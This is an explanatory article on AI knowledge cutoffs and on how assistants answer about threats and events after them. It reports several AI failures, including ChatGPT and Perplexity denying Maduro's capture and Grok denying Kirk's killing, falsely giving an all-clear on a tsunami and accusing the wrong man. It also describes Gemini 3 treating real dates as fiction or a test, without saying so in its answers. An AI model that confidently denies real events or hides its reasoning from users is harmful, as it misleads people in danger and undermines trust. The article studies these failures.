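# How AI assistants should answer questions about new threats that postdate their training

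## Knowledge cutoffs and the ways an assistant can answer past them

An AI assistant such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini is built around a large language model, a program that has learned to predict text from a very large collection of writing. Most of what the assistant can tell a user without looking anything up comes from that collection. The model's knowledge cutoff is the date after which the collection contains little or nothing.

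People also ask assistants about things that happened after the cutoff, such as whether a text message that arrived this morning is a scam, which version of a program is safe to run, or whether a fire near their town is spreading. When a threat is newer than the model's training data, the assistant may invent an answer, repeat an old one, deny that the threat exists, warn that its knowledge may be out of date, say that it does not know, or search the web. Its response depends on how the developer trained the model, what instructions it runs under, whether it has a search tool, and often how the user words the question.

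### How a model comes to have a cutoff, and keeps it

Developers build a model in stages, and the cutoff falls early. Anthropic (2026) outlines the stages for its model Claude Sonnet 5.5. The developer gathers text from the public internet, other datasets and the output of other models, then filters it and removes duplicates. In pretraining, the model repeatedly predicts the next fragment of this text, and each error leads to a small adjustment in its weights, the billions of numbers that make up the model. Post-training then turns the model into an assistant that answers questions the way the developer wants. Finally, the developer tests the model for safety and releases it.

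A model's weights stay fixed in ordinary use after release, so it can use new information from a conversation only until that conversation ends. Wikipedia's *Knowledge cutoff* describes the usual remedy, a system that fetches later information while the model is answering. Developers also write a few later facts by hand into the standing instructions that a model receives before each conversation. Willison (2026) reproduced one such notice from Claude's instructions, stating that Anthropic had suspended access to two of its own models in June 2026 to comply with US export controls. Handwritten notices work for a handful of events that a company expects questions about, but they cannot keep up with fraud.

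A model is already some months out of date when it launches. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* gives the model of that name a cutoff of 30 April 2026. AWS's *GPT-6 Astra*, from Amazon's cloud service, gives a launch date of 8 September 2026 and says the model will stay available until at least 8 September 2027. Its knowledge was four months old at launch and will be more than sixteen months old by the time Amazon withdraws it. The gap at launch can be much wider. Google released a preview of Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025 with a cutoff of January 2025, according to Google's *Gemini models*.

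Old models also stay in service because businesses build products on them, and changing the model can break a product. In September 2026 Google restricted its Gemini 2.5 models to existing users but said it would keep serving them "until further notice". About six weeks later it gave notice for two of them. Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes*, which collects Google's announcements, records that from 1 December requests for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 2.5 Flash go automatically to newer models, while the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite remains available. People who use a shop's or a bank's chatbot usually cannot see which model it runs on, so they may not notice that its cutoff is two years old or that it has moved forward overnight.

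### Why some developers publish two dates

Anthropic's *Choosing a model* distinguishes a training data cutoff, when the training data ends, from a reliable knowledge cutoff, the date up to which the model's knowledge is full and dependable. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, these were July 2025 and January 2025. The dates probably differ because people keep writing about an event long after it happens. A fraud first reported in June may get three news items that month, then police warnings, court reports and advice pages over the next two years. A model whose training data ends in July has been trained on only the news items, and may retain little of them.

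A single published date can therefore mislead. Anthropic's *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?*, a help page for the general public, says Claude Haiku 4.5 was trained on data up to July 2025. A comparison table in Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1*, written for software developers, gives February 2025 for the same model, because the table lists the date through which the model's knowledge is reliable. Both dates are correct, but a reader who sees only the help page will overestimate the reach of the model's reliable knowledge by five months. Documentation forms may be one reason developers publish the later date. Google's training-data summary for its Gemma 4 model, available from the AI Accountability Lab, has a field for the latest date of data collection.

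A model's knowledge of some subjects can stop many months before its stated cutoff. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.8 Flash* (2026) states a cutoff of March 2026 but warns that in some domains the model's knowledge may stop at January 2025, the cutoff for the Gemini 3 family as a whole. A plausible explanation is that Google added newer material on some subjects to a model whose basic training was older. A user asking about a fraud from autumn 2025 can therefore learn little from the stated cutoff about whether the model's training covered it.

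The table gives the dates for some models available in late 2026, including the current Claude range, listed in Anthropic's *Models overview*, and the old Flash-Lite model, listed in Google's *Gemini models*. The last column gives the time from the end of the stated month to the beginning of December 2026.

| Model | Stated knowledge cutoff | Age in December 2026 | Stated by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2, Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 | June 2026 | 5 months | Anthropic |
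| GPT-6 Astra | 30 April 2026 | 7 months | OpenAI |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | March 2026; January 2025 in some domains | 8 months; 22 months | Google DeepMind |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | February 2025 | 21 months | Anthropic |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | January 2025 | 22 months | Google |

These cutoffs are the developers' own statements. Researchers can estimate a model's effective cutoff, the date up to which it answers well, by asking it questions tied to specific dates. The effective cutoff may differ from the stated one.

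### What can go missing after the cutoff

The world can move away from a model's knowledge in at least three ways, and they call for different kinds of caution.

Facts that a model learned in training can become outdated. For example, a model may have learned that version 4.2 of a program is the safe one, which was true when people wrote it. Since then, someone has found a flaw in 4.2, and the safe version is now 4.5. When a user asks an ordinary question about this familiar program, the model can readily give the old answer, and the wording of the question may give no sign that it is out of date.

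A new threat, such as a scam that began last week, does not appear in the training data, so the model has no outdated information about it to repeat. This gap is in principle easier to detect than outdated information, because the name or method is unfamiliar. But a new scam usually resembles several old ones, and a model can base its answer on those without detecting that this one is new.

A statement that something has not happened can become false after a model's training ends. Security notices often state that nobody has yet seen criminals exploit a newly found flaw. A model that learned "there are no known attacks" learned something true, perhaps from many pages that agreed. The first attack makes the statement false, but until then people could take it as a reason to wait. This is probably the most deceptive of the three gaps, because the model has real evidence for its reassurance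 and such statements seldom include a date.

### Why threats are a hard case

Anthropic's *Understanding knowledge gaps in AI models* describes models' knowledge as solid on well-covered topics and "thin on anything rare, recent, or niche". A new threat is often all three. The people behind it also change their methods once warnings about the old ones spread, so the details that would identify it are the most likely to have changed.

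A surge in attacks in autumn 2026, after every cutoff in the table, makes this worse. CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (November 2026) reported that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre had seen "a marked rise" since September in attacks by people using AI tools. According to Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (November 2026), Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches by unauthorised access in the first sixteen days of October, compared with fewer than 200 a month in the spring, so the daily rate was at least nearly eight times higher. Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (November 2026) reported more than 100,000 newly recorded software vulnerabilities that year by the middle of November.

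The British agency also found that the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent rather than new in kind, and that good security practice would have stopped nearly all of them. So an out-of-date model can still give sound general advice, such as installing updates, refusing to hand over a password, and ringing the company on a number from an old bill. It goes wrong on particulars, such as which version, message or website is involved, and people tend to ask about these.

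### Six answers to one question

In an imaginary fraud, households begin to receive a letter in late November 2026 with their electricity supplier's logo, asking them to scan a code and re-register their meter before a new tariff starts. The code opens a page that collects bank details. A newspaper first reports the fraud on a Monday. The following Saturday, someone who received the letter asks an assistant whose model has a June 2026 cutoff whether the letter is genuine.

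The assistant might say that the letter is part of a national meter programme, give a deadline of 31 January, and supply a helpline number. No such programme ever existed. This is confabulation, a fluent, specific answer that was never correct and that the model does not flag as a guess. OpenAI's *Does ChatGPT tell the truth?* lists invented dates and references as forms of hallucination, the more common term, which also covers other confident errors. The user may scan the code or ring a number that belongs to a stranger. Much of the harm comes from the specific details, because people reasonably take detail as a sign that someone has checked.

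A stale answer was once correct but no longer is. Suppose a letter quoting a customer's correct account number was almost certainly real until October, when a data leak gave fraudsters access to those numbers. An assistant that still tells the user to check the account number is giving outdated advice. The error is hard to catch because a careful user who looks for confirmation will find plenty of older pages that agree.

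In a false denial, the assistant tells the user that a real event or threat did not happen or does not exist, for example by saying there is no meter letter scam. This talks the user out of a correct suspicion. If the user mentions the newspaper report, an assistant that trusts its memory over the user may call the report a hoax, which also damages the user's trust in an accurate source.

A hedge is an answer with a warning that it may be out of date. The assistant could say that the letter resembles older frauds, that its information ends in June 2026, and that the user should call the supplier on a known number before scanning anything. If the assistant has judged the letter correctly, the warning only delays the user by a few seconds. But if it wrongly says "this looks genuine, though my information may be out of date", the user bears the risk, and many users will act on the first half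 of the sentence.

Abstention means declining to answer because the model does not know. It adds no false claims, but it can still do harm when the model does know something useful. A worried person who is told only "I don't know" misses the advice about ringing the supplier, which was as good in December as in June, and may then decide what to do alone.

Search can supply the newspaper report itself, but it takes time and costs the operator money. It can also fail because the report is behind a paywall, the results include the fraudsters' page, or no one has written about the fraud yet. In that last case, an assistant that says "there are no reports" instead of "I found no reports" gives a false denial, which sounds better supported than one from memory because it follows a search. Search also depends on the search decision, in which the model or the software around it chooses whether to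 look anything up. OpenAI keeps ChatGPT's web tools on by default and advises users to look for cited sources as a sign that an answer drew on the web. Even with the tool available, a model may never search if it has high confidence in its outdated answer.

Wrongly reassuring the user can cost far more than wrongly advising caution. Suppose falling for the letter would cost the user $2,000 and calling the supplier would take $5 worth of time. If p is the probability that the letter is fraudulent, reassurance has an expected cost of 2,000p dollars, and advising a call costs $5. Reassurance is the better choice only when p is below 5/2,000, or one in 400. An assistant whose training data is five months old can seldom justify that much confidence from memory alone.

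### Calibration, and why a warning on everything is not enough

The calculation needs a probability, and the assistant's probability is useful only if the assistant is well calibrated, meaning that its confidence matches how often it is right. For example, if it gives a hundred answers with 80 per cent confidence each, about eighty should be correct. OpenAI warns users that ChatGPT may express high confidence in wrong answers, which is a failure of calibration.

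A developer might try to solve the problem by having the assistant attach the same warning to every answer. If a model correctly answers 98 of 100 questions about settled matters and 30 of 100 about current threats, it is right 64 per cent of the time overall. A uniform warning of "I am about 64 per cent sure" would therefore pass a test that pooled all 200 questions. But it would understate the model's accuracy by 34 points on settled questions, such as the boiling point of water, and overstate it by 34 points on current threats, such as the meter letter. Because the warning is the same on every answer, it doesn't help users tell good answers from bad ones, and they learn to skip it. A model that is equally uncertain about everything also has no basis for choosing which questions to search, so it must search every time or never.

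Models that know more are not reliably better calibrated. DeepLearning.AI's article *Behold Mythos!* reports that Claude Fable 5 ranked first for accuracy on AA-Omniscience, a test of factual recall and the tendency to make facts up, but fifteenth for refusing or admitting ignorance instead of answering wrongly. Anthropic found a milder version of this pattern when it asked Claude Sonnet 5.5 factual questions on 41 subjects without letting it look anything up. The model got more questions right than its predecessor, Sonnet 5, but also slightly more wrong, so it declined fewer. It still scored higher than Sonnet 5 when Anthropic weighed right answers against wrong ones. Both tests measure general factual recall, so they are only indirect evidence about new threats, but an extra wrong answer about a letter asking for bank details may harm a reader much more than an extra right answer about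 history helps.

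## The capture of Nicolás Maduro: chatbots that denied a real event

Early on Saturday 3 January 2026, US forces struck Venezuela and captured its president, Nicolás Maduro. Garcia Cano and Toropin (2026) reported both events for the Associated Press in a story that Fortune published at 8.35 am Eastern time. Shortly before 9 am, the technology magazine WIRED asked four AI assistants why the United States had invaded Venezuela and captured its leader. Two replied that neither event had happened.

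### What the assistants replied

WIRED tested the free, default versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini because most people use those. It also tested Perplexity, an AI search engine whose maker advertises "accurate, trusted, and real-time answers to any question". *The US Invaded Venezuela and Captured Nicolás Maduro*, a post on the technology news forum Slashdot, quotes the two failures at length.

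ChatGPT's answer began "That didn't happen" and stated that Maduro was still in power. It attributed the question to a mix-up, possibly caused by sensational headlines, misinformation on social media, or sanctions or rhetoric that people had mistaken for military action. Perplexity answered that credible reporting did not support the premise, and that any sensational claims the user had seen "likely originate from misinformation or hypothetical scenarios". It also described Maduro as president "as of late 2025", which dated the information to the previous year, but the rest of the answer treated it as current.

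The other two assistants, Claude and Google's, got it right. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of language models, noted this in *Why ChatGPT can't be trusted with breaking news*, after WIRED's executive editor asked him to explain the other chatbots' errors. One Slashdot reader said that Claude usually responds to such questions with its cutoff date, then either searches unprompted or waits until the user tells it to.

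### The retests

The Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University put WIRED's question to ChatGPT again on Monday 5 January, and ChatGPT searched the web and answered correctly. CJR's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don't They?* (2026) explains that the version WIRED used had a knowledge cutoff of September 2024, and that OpenAI is unlikely to have retrained it over a weekend. The Tow Center argued that if the cutoff were the problem, ChatGPT would have given outdated answers both times. It concluded that the fault lay in how ChatGPT decided whether to search, because that decision differed between the two days.

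To avoid the cost and delay of needless searches, companies use automated routing software that chooses which tools to use based on the prompt and its context. This can go wrong. Perplexity spokesperson Jesse Dwyer told WIRED that the company's system had flagged the magazine's question as "likely fraud". The Tow Center inferred that Perplexity had used less computation on the question, so the answer may have relied on outdated data. A filter may well mistake a question that presupposes an astonishing event for an attempt to plant a false story. If that happened here, the filter would be least reliable when people most need a current answer.

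Two informal checks support the Tow Center's inference. Marcus got a correct answer from ChatGPT a couple of hours after the failure, and a Slashdot reader found ChatGPT, Gemini and Microsoft's Copilot all up to date that afternoon. Retraining a large model takes longer than that, so it can't explain the correct answers. The actual cause is less clear. Marcus suspected that people at OpenAI had patched this problem. The growing coverage may instead have made a search more likely, or ChatGPT might have searched on some attempts even at nine o'clock. A few single queries can't separate these explanations, and measuring how often an assistant searches requires a systematic audit.

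Searching did not always fix the problem either, because ChatGPT could find accurate reports and still answer from its training data. For *How AI Has Skewed Narrative of Venezuelan President Nicolas Maduro's Capture* (2026), published the same Monday, a journalist at the Indian news outlet Republic World asked four assistants whether Donald Trump had captured Maduro. Gemini, Grok and Perplexity confirmed it. ChatGPT drew on news articles and social media posts about the capture but presented them as speculation. Later in the test, it said that Trump was not the sitting president and that the capture was fictitious.

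This kind of error seems to account for a minority of wrong answers. In February 2026, Suzgun, Shen and colleagues put 2,100 multiple-choice questions about same-day BBC reporting to six chatbots (*Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, 2026). They attributed 8 per cent of the 1,497 wrong answers to the model overriding the evidence it found with its own reasoning or prior beliefs, and more than 70 per cent to searches that returned the wrong source or nothing useful.

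### Expected behaviour or a product defect

WIRED called the wrong answers "expected behavior". It blamed the knowledge cutoff and reminded readers that assistants' information is likely to be out of date. Some Slashdot readers agreed, pointing out that nobody designed these products as news services.

The Tow Center objected that this makes users responsible for something they can neither see nor control, because they would have to guess that the routing software had misread their question. OpenAI advertises that ChatGPT "will choose to search the Web based on what you ask", and Perplexity advertises real-time content from the web. In the Tow Center's view, a product is defective if the company sells search as the feature that keeps answers current and the search doesn't start on a plain question about current events.

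Marcus blamed the model itself. He argued that a language model on its own correlates words from its training and lacks a stable picture of the world that it can revise. In his view, search and other tools are add-ons that vary in reliability, and companies keep patching individual errors by hand without disclosing it. On this account, a false denial has the same cause as any other hallucination, and fixing one does little to prevent the next.

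In Suzgun and colleagues' tests, the chatbots answered 51 to 61 per cent of the questions correctly with search switched off, where guessing among five options would give 20 per cent. With search on, they answered 89 to 97 per cent correctly. Marcus is therefore right that the model alone is a poor guide to the news, but with the additions he distrusts, the chatbots were usually correct. The conditions were favourable, though, because the researchers enabled search for every model, put the day's date in the questions and drew on a well-indexed news source. When they repeated part of the test without answer options, accuracy fell by 16 to 17 percentage points.

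It has also become harder to argue that this behaviour is expected. Five hours after a gunman shot at Trump at a rally in July 2024, ChatGPT was still denying that there had been an assassination attempt, the NZ Herald reported. An OpenAI spokesperson replied that ChatGPT was not a real-time product. That was a fair description in 2024, but it does not fit an assistant that OpenAI now advertises as choosing when to search. The Tow Center has the stronger argument about the product, but its complaint about search omits a point made by another Slashdot reader, who wrote that few people would have objected if the assistants had just said they did not know about recent events.

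### How "no record" turns into "it did not happen"

When a model finds no record of an event in its training data, that is sometimes good evidence that the event didn't happen. Suppose that half the people who ask why an army captured some president are asking about a real event. If the event would fall before the model's cutoff, and the training data had a 99 per cent chance of covering it, then finding nothing lowers the probability that it happened from 50 per cent to about 1 per cent. If the event would fall after the cutoff, the training data would contain nothing whether or not it happened, so the probability stays at 50 per cent. The model then has reason to search but not to deny the event. A chatbot that falsely denies a recent event is treating it as though it would have happened before the cutoff. The mistake gets worse with bigger events, because the training data would almost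 certainly have covered a big event before the cutoff.

ChatGPT gave this reasoning in an argument with a blogger, who published the transcript on In That Howling Infinite in April 2026 as *Arguing with a gaslighting chatbot*. More than three months after the raid, ChatGPT still said Maduro was in Caracas. It argued that the arrest of a sitting head of state "would dominate every front page" and lead to emergency UN sessions and broken diplomatic relations, and it said none of this had happened. When the blogger listed outlets that had reported the capture, including CNN, NPR and Al Jazeera, ChatGPT suggested that a search tool had assembled a false consensus or that the pages were spoofs. It conceded that it should have begun by saying it was not aware of the event, then denied the event again. This is one user's conversation, and a model's account of its own errors is poor evidence of their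 cause. But the transcript shows that a list of sources may help little once a model treats its lack of information about an event as proof that it didn't happen.

Post-training may make denial more likely. Developers train assistants on questions with false premises so that they learn to correct users' mistakes. *Chunky Post-Training* (2026) examines one model, Tülu 3, whose training included about 11,000 prompts that taught it to push back against users. About 250 of these were about events that never happened, such as when James Watt invented the airplane, and the correct response was that he did not. The model learned to reject questions of the same form even when their premises were true, and denied that Benjamin Franklin had invented the lightning rod. The researchers reduced the error by removing the examples that caused it, or by adding examples of true facts with correct answers.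 A similar habit could have contributed to ChatGPT's reply, because WIRED's question also presupposed that the event had happened. Whether it did is unknown, since the experiment tested a different model on settled history.

Systems that check a question's assumptions before answering show a related fault. *Don't 'Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About* (2026) reports tests of several such methods, including some versions that used search, on four sets of general and medical knowledge questions. Whenever a method got better at rejecting false assumptions, it got worse at answering questions whose assumptions were true. The researchers traced the loss to the fact-checking step, which often rejected assumptions it could not verify. A model can't verify a threat newer than its training cutoff from memory, so a checker of this kind would tend to reject warnings about it.

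The explanations about headlines and misinformation probably follow from the denial. A language model writes each sentence to fit the ones before it, so a reply that opens with "That didn't happen" is likely to go on to explain why the user thinks it did.

### The killing of Charlie Kirk

A gunman killed the American activist Charlie Kirk at a Utah university on 10 September 2025. Over the next two days, AI accounts on the social network X denied the killing and invented facts about it. CBS News found a dozen posts from 11 September in which Grok, X's built-in chatbot, said Kirk was alive. Other Grok posts called the FBI's reward offer a hoax. Perplexity's account called the shooting a "hypothetical scenario" and suggested that a White House statement on Kirk's death was a fabrication. When users shared authentic video of the shooting, Grok described it as a "meme edit" made for comic effect,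 according to The Star's *False AI 'fact-checks' stir online chaos after Kirk assassination* (2025).

CBS News also identified ten posts in which Grok named the wrong suspect. One man it accused was a 77-year-old retired banker living in Toronto, and Grok attributed the accusation to CNN and the New York Times. Perplexity said its bot on X had missed improvements made elsewhere, and removed the bot.

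S. Shyam Sundar, who directs a centre for responsible AI at Penn State University, told CBS News that these systems rely on how likely an event is and may also draw on doubts people have posted. Both would make denial more likely here, since the killing of a well-known person on any given day is very unlikely and conspiracy theorists were already calling the video a fake. Old training data explains less here than in WIRED's test, because the bots were replying among current posts.

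Grok made the same kind of error three months later. After the December 2025 attack on a Jewish festival at Bondi Beach in Sydney, it described a verified clip of a man wresting a gun from an attacker as an old video of someone climbing a palm tree. It acknowledged that another clip was genuine only after a user pressed it to look again, according to The Star's *Grok spews misinformation about deadly Australia shooting* (2025).

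### When the denied event is a danger

Someone who heard from a chatbot on 3 January that Maduro was still in Caracas lost little, because they had no decision to make that morning and any front page would have corrected the error. But a warning about a new threat matters because people need to act on it, often within hours. If a chatbot wrongly denies the threat, it tells them they don't need to act, just when they have most reason to hope that is true.

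On 29 July 2025 a magnitude 8.8 earthquake off Russia's Pacific coast set off tsunami alerts around the ocean. The Pacific Tsunami Warning Center issued a warning for Hawaii at 2.43 pm. The Star's *US tech companies skewered over false tsunami information* (2025) reports that Grok told users the centre had cancelled the warning at 3.23 pm and that "Hawaii is safe". The warning stayed in force until after 10.30 pm, and the waves did not reach the islands until the evening. Four minutes after the false all-clear, Grok correctly told another user that evacuations were under way, so two neighbours asking the same question could have received opposite advice. A user who believed the all-clear could have gone back to the beach during the seven hours the warning remained in force, but the danger passed without major damage and the error seems to have caused no harm this time.

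Denials of small threats are also likely to last longer. Maduro's capture filled the news within hours, and ChatGPT's answer improved the same day. A new scam may get one article in a local paper, so the routing software is less likely to trigger a search, and a search would find little. In the first days of most frauds, reliable sources are scarce and questionable ones abundant. Morgan Wack, a political scientist at the University of Zurich, has found that AI tools give inaccurate information more often under those conditions.

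The Tow Center also feared that replies like Perplexity's would persuade users that someone had manipulated them. If users suspect the police or their bank, they may also distrust the next warning from that source.

### The opposite error

An assistant that accepted whatever users told it would never wrongly contradict them, but it would fail those who had been deceived. Someone who has received the fraudulent meter letter and asks how to re-register before the new tariff starts already believes the letter's false claim, and needs the assistant to reject it.

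Assistants also accept false claims about the news. Suzgun and colleagues rewrote some of their news questions to include one subtle falsehood, such as a wrong attribution or an invented detail. Four leading models answered 88 to 96 per cent of the ordinary questions correctly, but only 19 to 70 per cent of the rewritten ones. The most vulnerable model accepted the false premise 64 per cent of the time. In the same month as the Maduro raid, NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) tested 11 chatbots, including ChatGPT and Perplexity, on ten false claims then spreading online. The chatbots repeated the claims more than 28 per cent of the time.

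Full Fact, a British fact-checking organisation, found both errors in one series of answers. In a trial that began in February 2026, it asked Grok whether Keir Starmer had banned Zohran Mamdani, the mayor of New York, from the UK. Grok correctly said no, but attributed to Mamdani a remark he had not made. When Full Fact asked again after publishing its own article, Grok left out the invented remark but denied that Mamdani was mayor. Full Fact used the models through developer channels, and Google and OpenAI objected that this does not represent what ordinary users see.

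Developers once avoided some of these errors by having assistants decline to answer. In July 2024, Gemini and Copilot refused many questions about the US election, while ChatGPT denied that the attempt on Trump's life had happened. A year later, according to Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025), the chatbots that NewsGuard tested answered every question. NewsGuard attributed part of the rise in repeated falsehoods to the chatbots' greater willingness to answer.

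Later tests of assistants with web access are more encouraging. In March 2026, a journalist for Tom's Guide asked three assistants about US and Israeli strikes that had begun days before (*I tested ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude on the Iran war*). All three reported the events, though ChatGPT and Gemini added details that the journalist could not confirm or found to be wrong. All three also rejected an invented peace accord, though the prompt helped by suggesting that it might not exist.

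For NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), NPR and NewsGuard tested six chatbots in July with 30 questions based on recent state propaganda. On average, the chatbots debunked the false story about three-quarters of the time. When asked why Ukraine had bombed a historic monastery, which Russia had in fact shelled, every chatbot rejected the premise. WIRED's question in January had the same form, but its startling premise was true, so an assistant can't tell from the wording alone whether to reject such a premise.

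An assistant needs evidence from outside the model to tell a real new event from an invented one, so training the model to be more sceptical or more trusting mostly exchanges one error for the other. In Suzgun and colleagues' test, Gemini 3 Pro flagged 80 per cent of the false premises but answered only 55 per cent of the questions correctly. Grok 4 flagged 59 per cent and answered 70 per cent correctly, because its search often found the true facts even when it had not noticed the false premise. When a search finds nothing, or the assistant has no search tool, it can still follow a rule of neither confirming nor denying the event. If the user asks about a warning, it can add that they should act as though the danger is real until an official source says otherwise.

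## Gemini 3 and the year 2025: whether models know the date and where their knowledge ends

An assistant needs the correct current date to work out how old its knowledge is. In November 2025, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy tried an early version of Google's Gemini 3 and could not get it to accept that the year was 2025. Google released the model publicly on 18 November (Goldman, 2025, *Google releases its heavily hyped Gemini 3 AI in a sweeping rollout*).

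*Gemini 3 Pro Is a Vast Intelligence With No Spine*, a review that collects early users' impressions, quotes Karpathy as saying that the model "refused to believe me that it is 2025" and kept suggesting that he was tricking it. When he gave it articles and images from that year, it said he had faked them with generative AI and listed supposed giveaways in real Wikipedia entries and Google image search thumbnails. Karpathy then noticed that he had left the search tool off. Once he turned it on, the model searched the web and accepted the date.

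Digital Watch's *Gemini 3 struggles to accept the year 2025* attributes the model's disbelief to training data that ran only through 2024 and to the lack of an internet connection. These explain why the model had no record of 2025, but it could still have accepted the articles it was shown. It rejected them because it started from a wrong date and held to it. Suppose a model puts the chance that the year is 2025 at one in 10,000, and the chance that a user would fake articles from the future at one in 100. Either would account for the articles, so after reading them the model should still consider forgery a hundred times more likely than the year being 2025. More articles barely help, because a user willing to fake one could fake several. Search results are better evidence because the user doesn't supply them.

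The reasoning is sound, but it starts from the wrong year. Nobody outside Google and its early testers could have used Gemini 3 before November 2025, so a default guess of 2024 was wrong in every public conversation. A model with no other information should assume that months or years have passed since its training cutoff.

### A correct date that the model treated as fiction

Karpathy thought his version might have had a "stale system prompt", meaning that Google's standing instructions to the model were out of date. If those instructions contained an old date, the model was partly following them. But other users saw the same error when the date was right.

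In *Gemini 3 is Evaluation-Paranoid and Contaminated*, Alice Blair, who writes a newsletter about AI, describes asking the model to edit an issue on recent events. The instructions gave the date as 18 November 2025, but in the reasoning summary that Google displays, the model treated the newsletter as "a purely fictional scenario with 2025 as the date". It also treated OpenAI's GPT-5, which was already in use, as part of the fiction. Its answer gave ordinary editing suggestions and did not mention that it had treated the newsletter as fiction, so a user who read only the answer would not have known.

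The behaviour lasted for months. In February 2026, *Gemini's Hypothetical Present* reported similar reasoning from Gemini 3 Pro with search switched on. Asked who led the US Department of War, the model gave the right name but reasoned that the search results suggested "alternate reality or satire". On another question, it took the date in its prompt, 12 February 2026, as further evidence that someone was testing it. According to the post, the final answers were nearly always reasonable, but the model first spent a lot of time and computation building hypothetical scenarios.

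When search results are plentiful, the error mostly wastes effort. It could matter more for a new scam with little coverage, because the model has less evidence to counter its doubt.

Blair suspected that Google had trained the model on so many tests that it now treated ordinary requests as tests. A reader of the February post suggested that the behaviour was a side effect of training the model to resist prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in text the model reads. Both are outsiders' guesses, and the problem is older than Gemini 3. In *Gemini 2.5 is convinced it is 2024*, a post from April 2025 on Google's developer forum, a user reports that the earlier model attributed 2025 dates to a faulty system clock. When the user questioned this, the model produced an apology and then described 3 April 2025 as "only about a year from now".

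### Two notions of the current year

In *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?*, Stanford researchers van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026) examined where a model's estimate of the current year comes from. They measured the estimate in two ways and found that the results can differ.

The first method uses verb tense. The researchers gave a model the words "In 1960 there" and measured how likely it was to continue with "was" or "were" rather than "is", "are" or "will". They repeated this for other years. The past tense is more likely for early years and the present or future for late ones. The model's tense-based year is the first year for which the past tense is less likely. For the second method, they asked the model directly, using ten prompts such as "As of today, what is the year?", and averaged the answers to get the declared year.

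Models learn the tense-based year in pretraining, from the way people write about the past and future. Across 13 models that had only been through pretraining, it fell within 0.85 years of the end of the training data on average. The researchers could follow the process in OLMo 2 because its developer publishes the training data. OLMo 2 is pretrained in two stages on different text. When the second stage began, the tense-based year moved from 2021 to 2023 in the smaller version and from 2022 to 2024 in the larger one. Counting how often each tense follows "In [year] there" in the training text gave 2020 for the first stage and 2024 for the second.

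The declared year comes from post-training. Before post-training, the smaller OLMo 2 gave years that averaged 2011 and varied widely from prompt to prompt. After the first round of training on example conversations, it answered 2023 to every prompt. The researchers then repeated this training with altered examples. When they removed all examples that contained years, the model still answered consistently, but with 2021. When they added 200 to every year in the examples, it answered 2223. Learning to follow instructions therefore made the answer consistent, and the years in the example conversations largely determined which year the model gave.

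The two notions also work differently inside the model. The tense depends on a small, identifiable part of the model's activity at the digits of the year, and the researchers could change the tense by swapping that part between prompts. They found no comparable mechanism for the declared year, and the parts that mattered changed with the wording of the question.

### What today's date in a prompt can do

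Developers commonly put today's date in a model's standing instructions. Van Adrichem and colleagues tested the effect in 351 trials, using the line "The current year is" followed by each year from 1900 to 2250. The year the model stated matched the line in 94.6 per cent of trials, while the year implied by its use of tense matched in 1.7 per cent.

Those figures come from one small model, a one-billion-parameter version of OLMo 2 that the researchers had trained with a line of this kind in its instructions. Without that training, the same model declared the right year in only 50.7 per cent of trials, and its tense-based year matched in 1.4 per cent. Other models varied widely. Three models in Alibaba's Qwen3.5 family declared the right year every time, but their tense-based years matched in 0.6, 1.1 and 53.3 per cent of trials. Larger models did not always do better, since the 12-billion-parameter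 version of Google's Gemma 3 declared the right year in 98.6 per cent of trials and the 27-billion-parameter version in only 29.6 per cent.

The date line probably works better in practice than the figure of 1.7 per cent, or six trials out of 351, suggests. The researchers report that the tense-based year always stayed between 2019 and 2030, so at most twelve trials could have matched, and six did. If the tense-based year had never moved, only one would have matched. An assistant needs to move its sense of the present forward by a year or two, while the experiment mostly tested moves of decades or centuries. In the one trial with a near-future target that the researchers describe in detail, the line gave the year as 2029 and the tense-based year also became 2029.

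Tense is also only an indirect measure of what a user cares about. A model could write "In 2026 there will be" and still correctly infer that its advice on a program is eighteen months old. The study did not test whether a mismatch between the two years leads to more stale answers.

It does give developers a reason not to rely on asking a model what year it is, because a model that answers correctly may not use that year in the rest of its work. Other methods of updating the model have the same limitation. When the researchers edited the model's weights to change the tense-based year, the declared year stayed at 2022 or 2023, and edits aimed at the declared year left the tense-based year about where it was. Blair's newsletter is a practical example of the same split, since Gemini had the date but treated it in its reasoning as part of a story.

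Knowing the date does not give a model new facts, and the model may also lack the latest facts from before its cutoff. van Adrichem and colleagues asked the OLMo 2 models for the most recent instance of 18 recurring things, such as the host city of the Summer Olympics or the winner of the Nobel Peace Prize. Before post-training, the models gave the answer that was current at their cutoff only 4 per cent of the time, and 81 per cent of the time they gave one that had been correct earlier. The training text probably includes pages from many years, with different cities listed as the latest host, and the newest pages are a small minority. A model can therefore give an outdated answer about something that changed well before its cutoff.

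### Measuring where knowledge ends

The age of a model's knowledge is the time since its effective cutoff. Researchers estimate that cutoff by asking the model questions tied to specific dates and finding the date after which it stops answering correctly.

*LLMLagBench* (Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues, 2025) tested models on 1,713 questions drawn from news reports published between 2021 and 2025, about seven a week. The researchers hand-picked questions that nobody could have answered with confidence before the event, such as on what date the actor Adan Canto died. A second model scored each answer from 0 to 2, and the researchers then used a statistical method to look for dates at which the average score dropped.

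Grok 4's first drop came in November 2024, the month xAI gives as the model's cutoff. Claude Sonnet 4's average fell twice, from 1.25 to 0.93 in February 2023 and then to 0.05 in December 2024, close to Anthropic's stated cutoff of January 2025. Claude Sonnet 4 had only partial knowledge of news from the nearly two years before that stated cutoff.

Pęzik and colleagues suggest that a double drop may reflect separate phases of training. But more than ten of the models they tested, from nine developers, had a drop in February 2023. Nine companies are unlikely to have ended a phase of training in the same month. A source of web text that they all used or a change in the difficulty of the questions could explain the drop.

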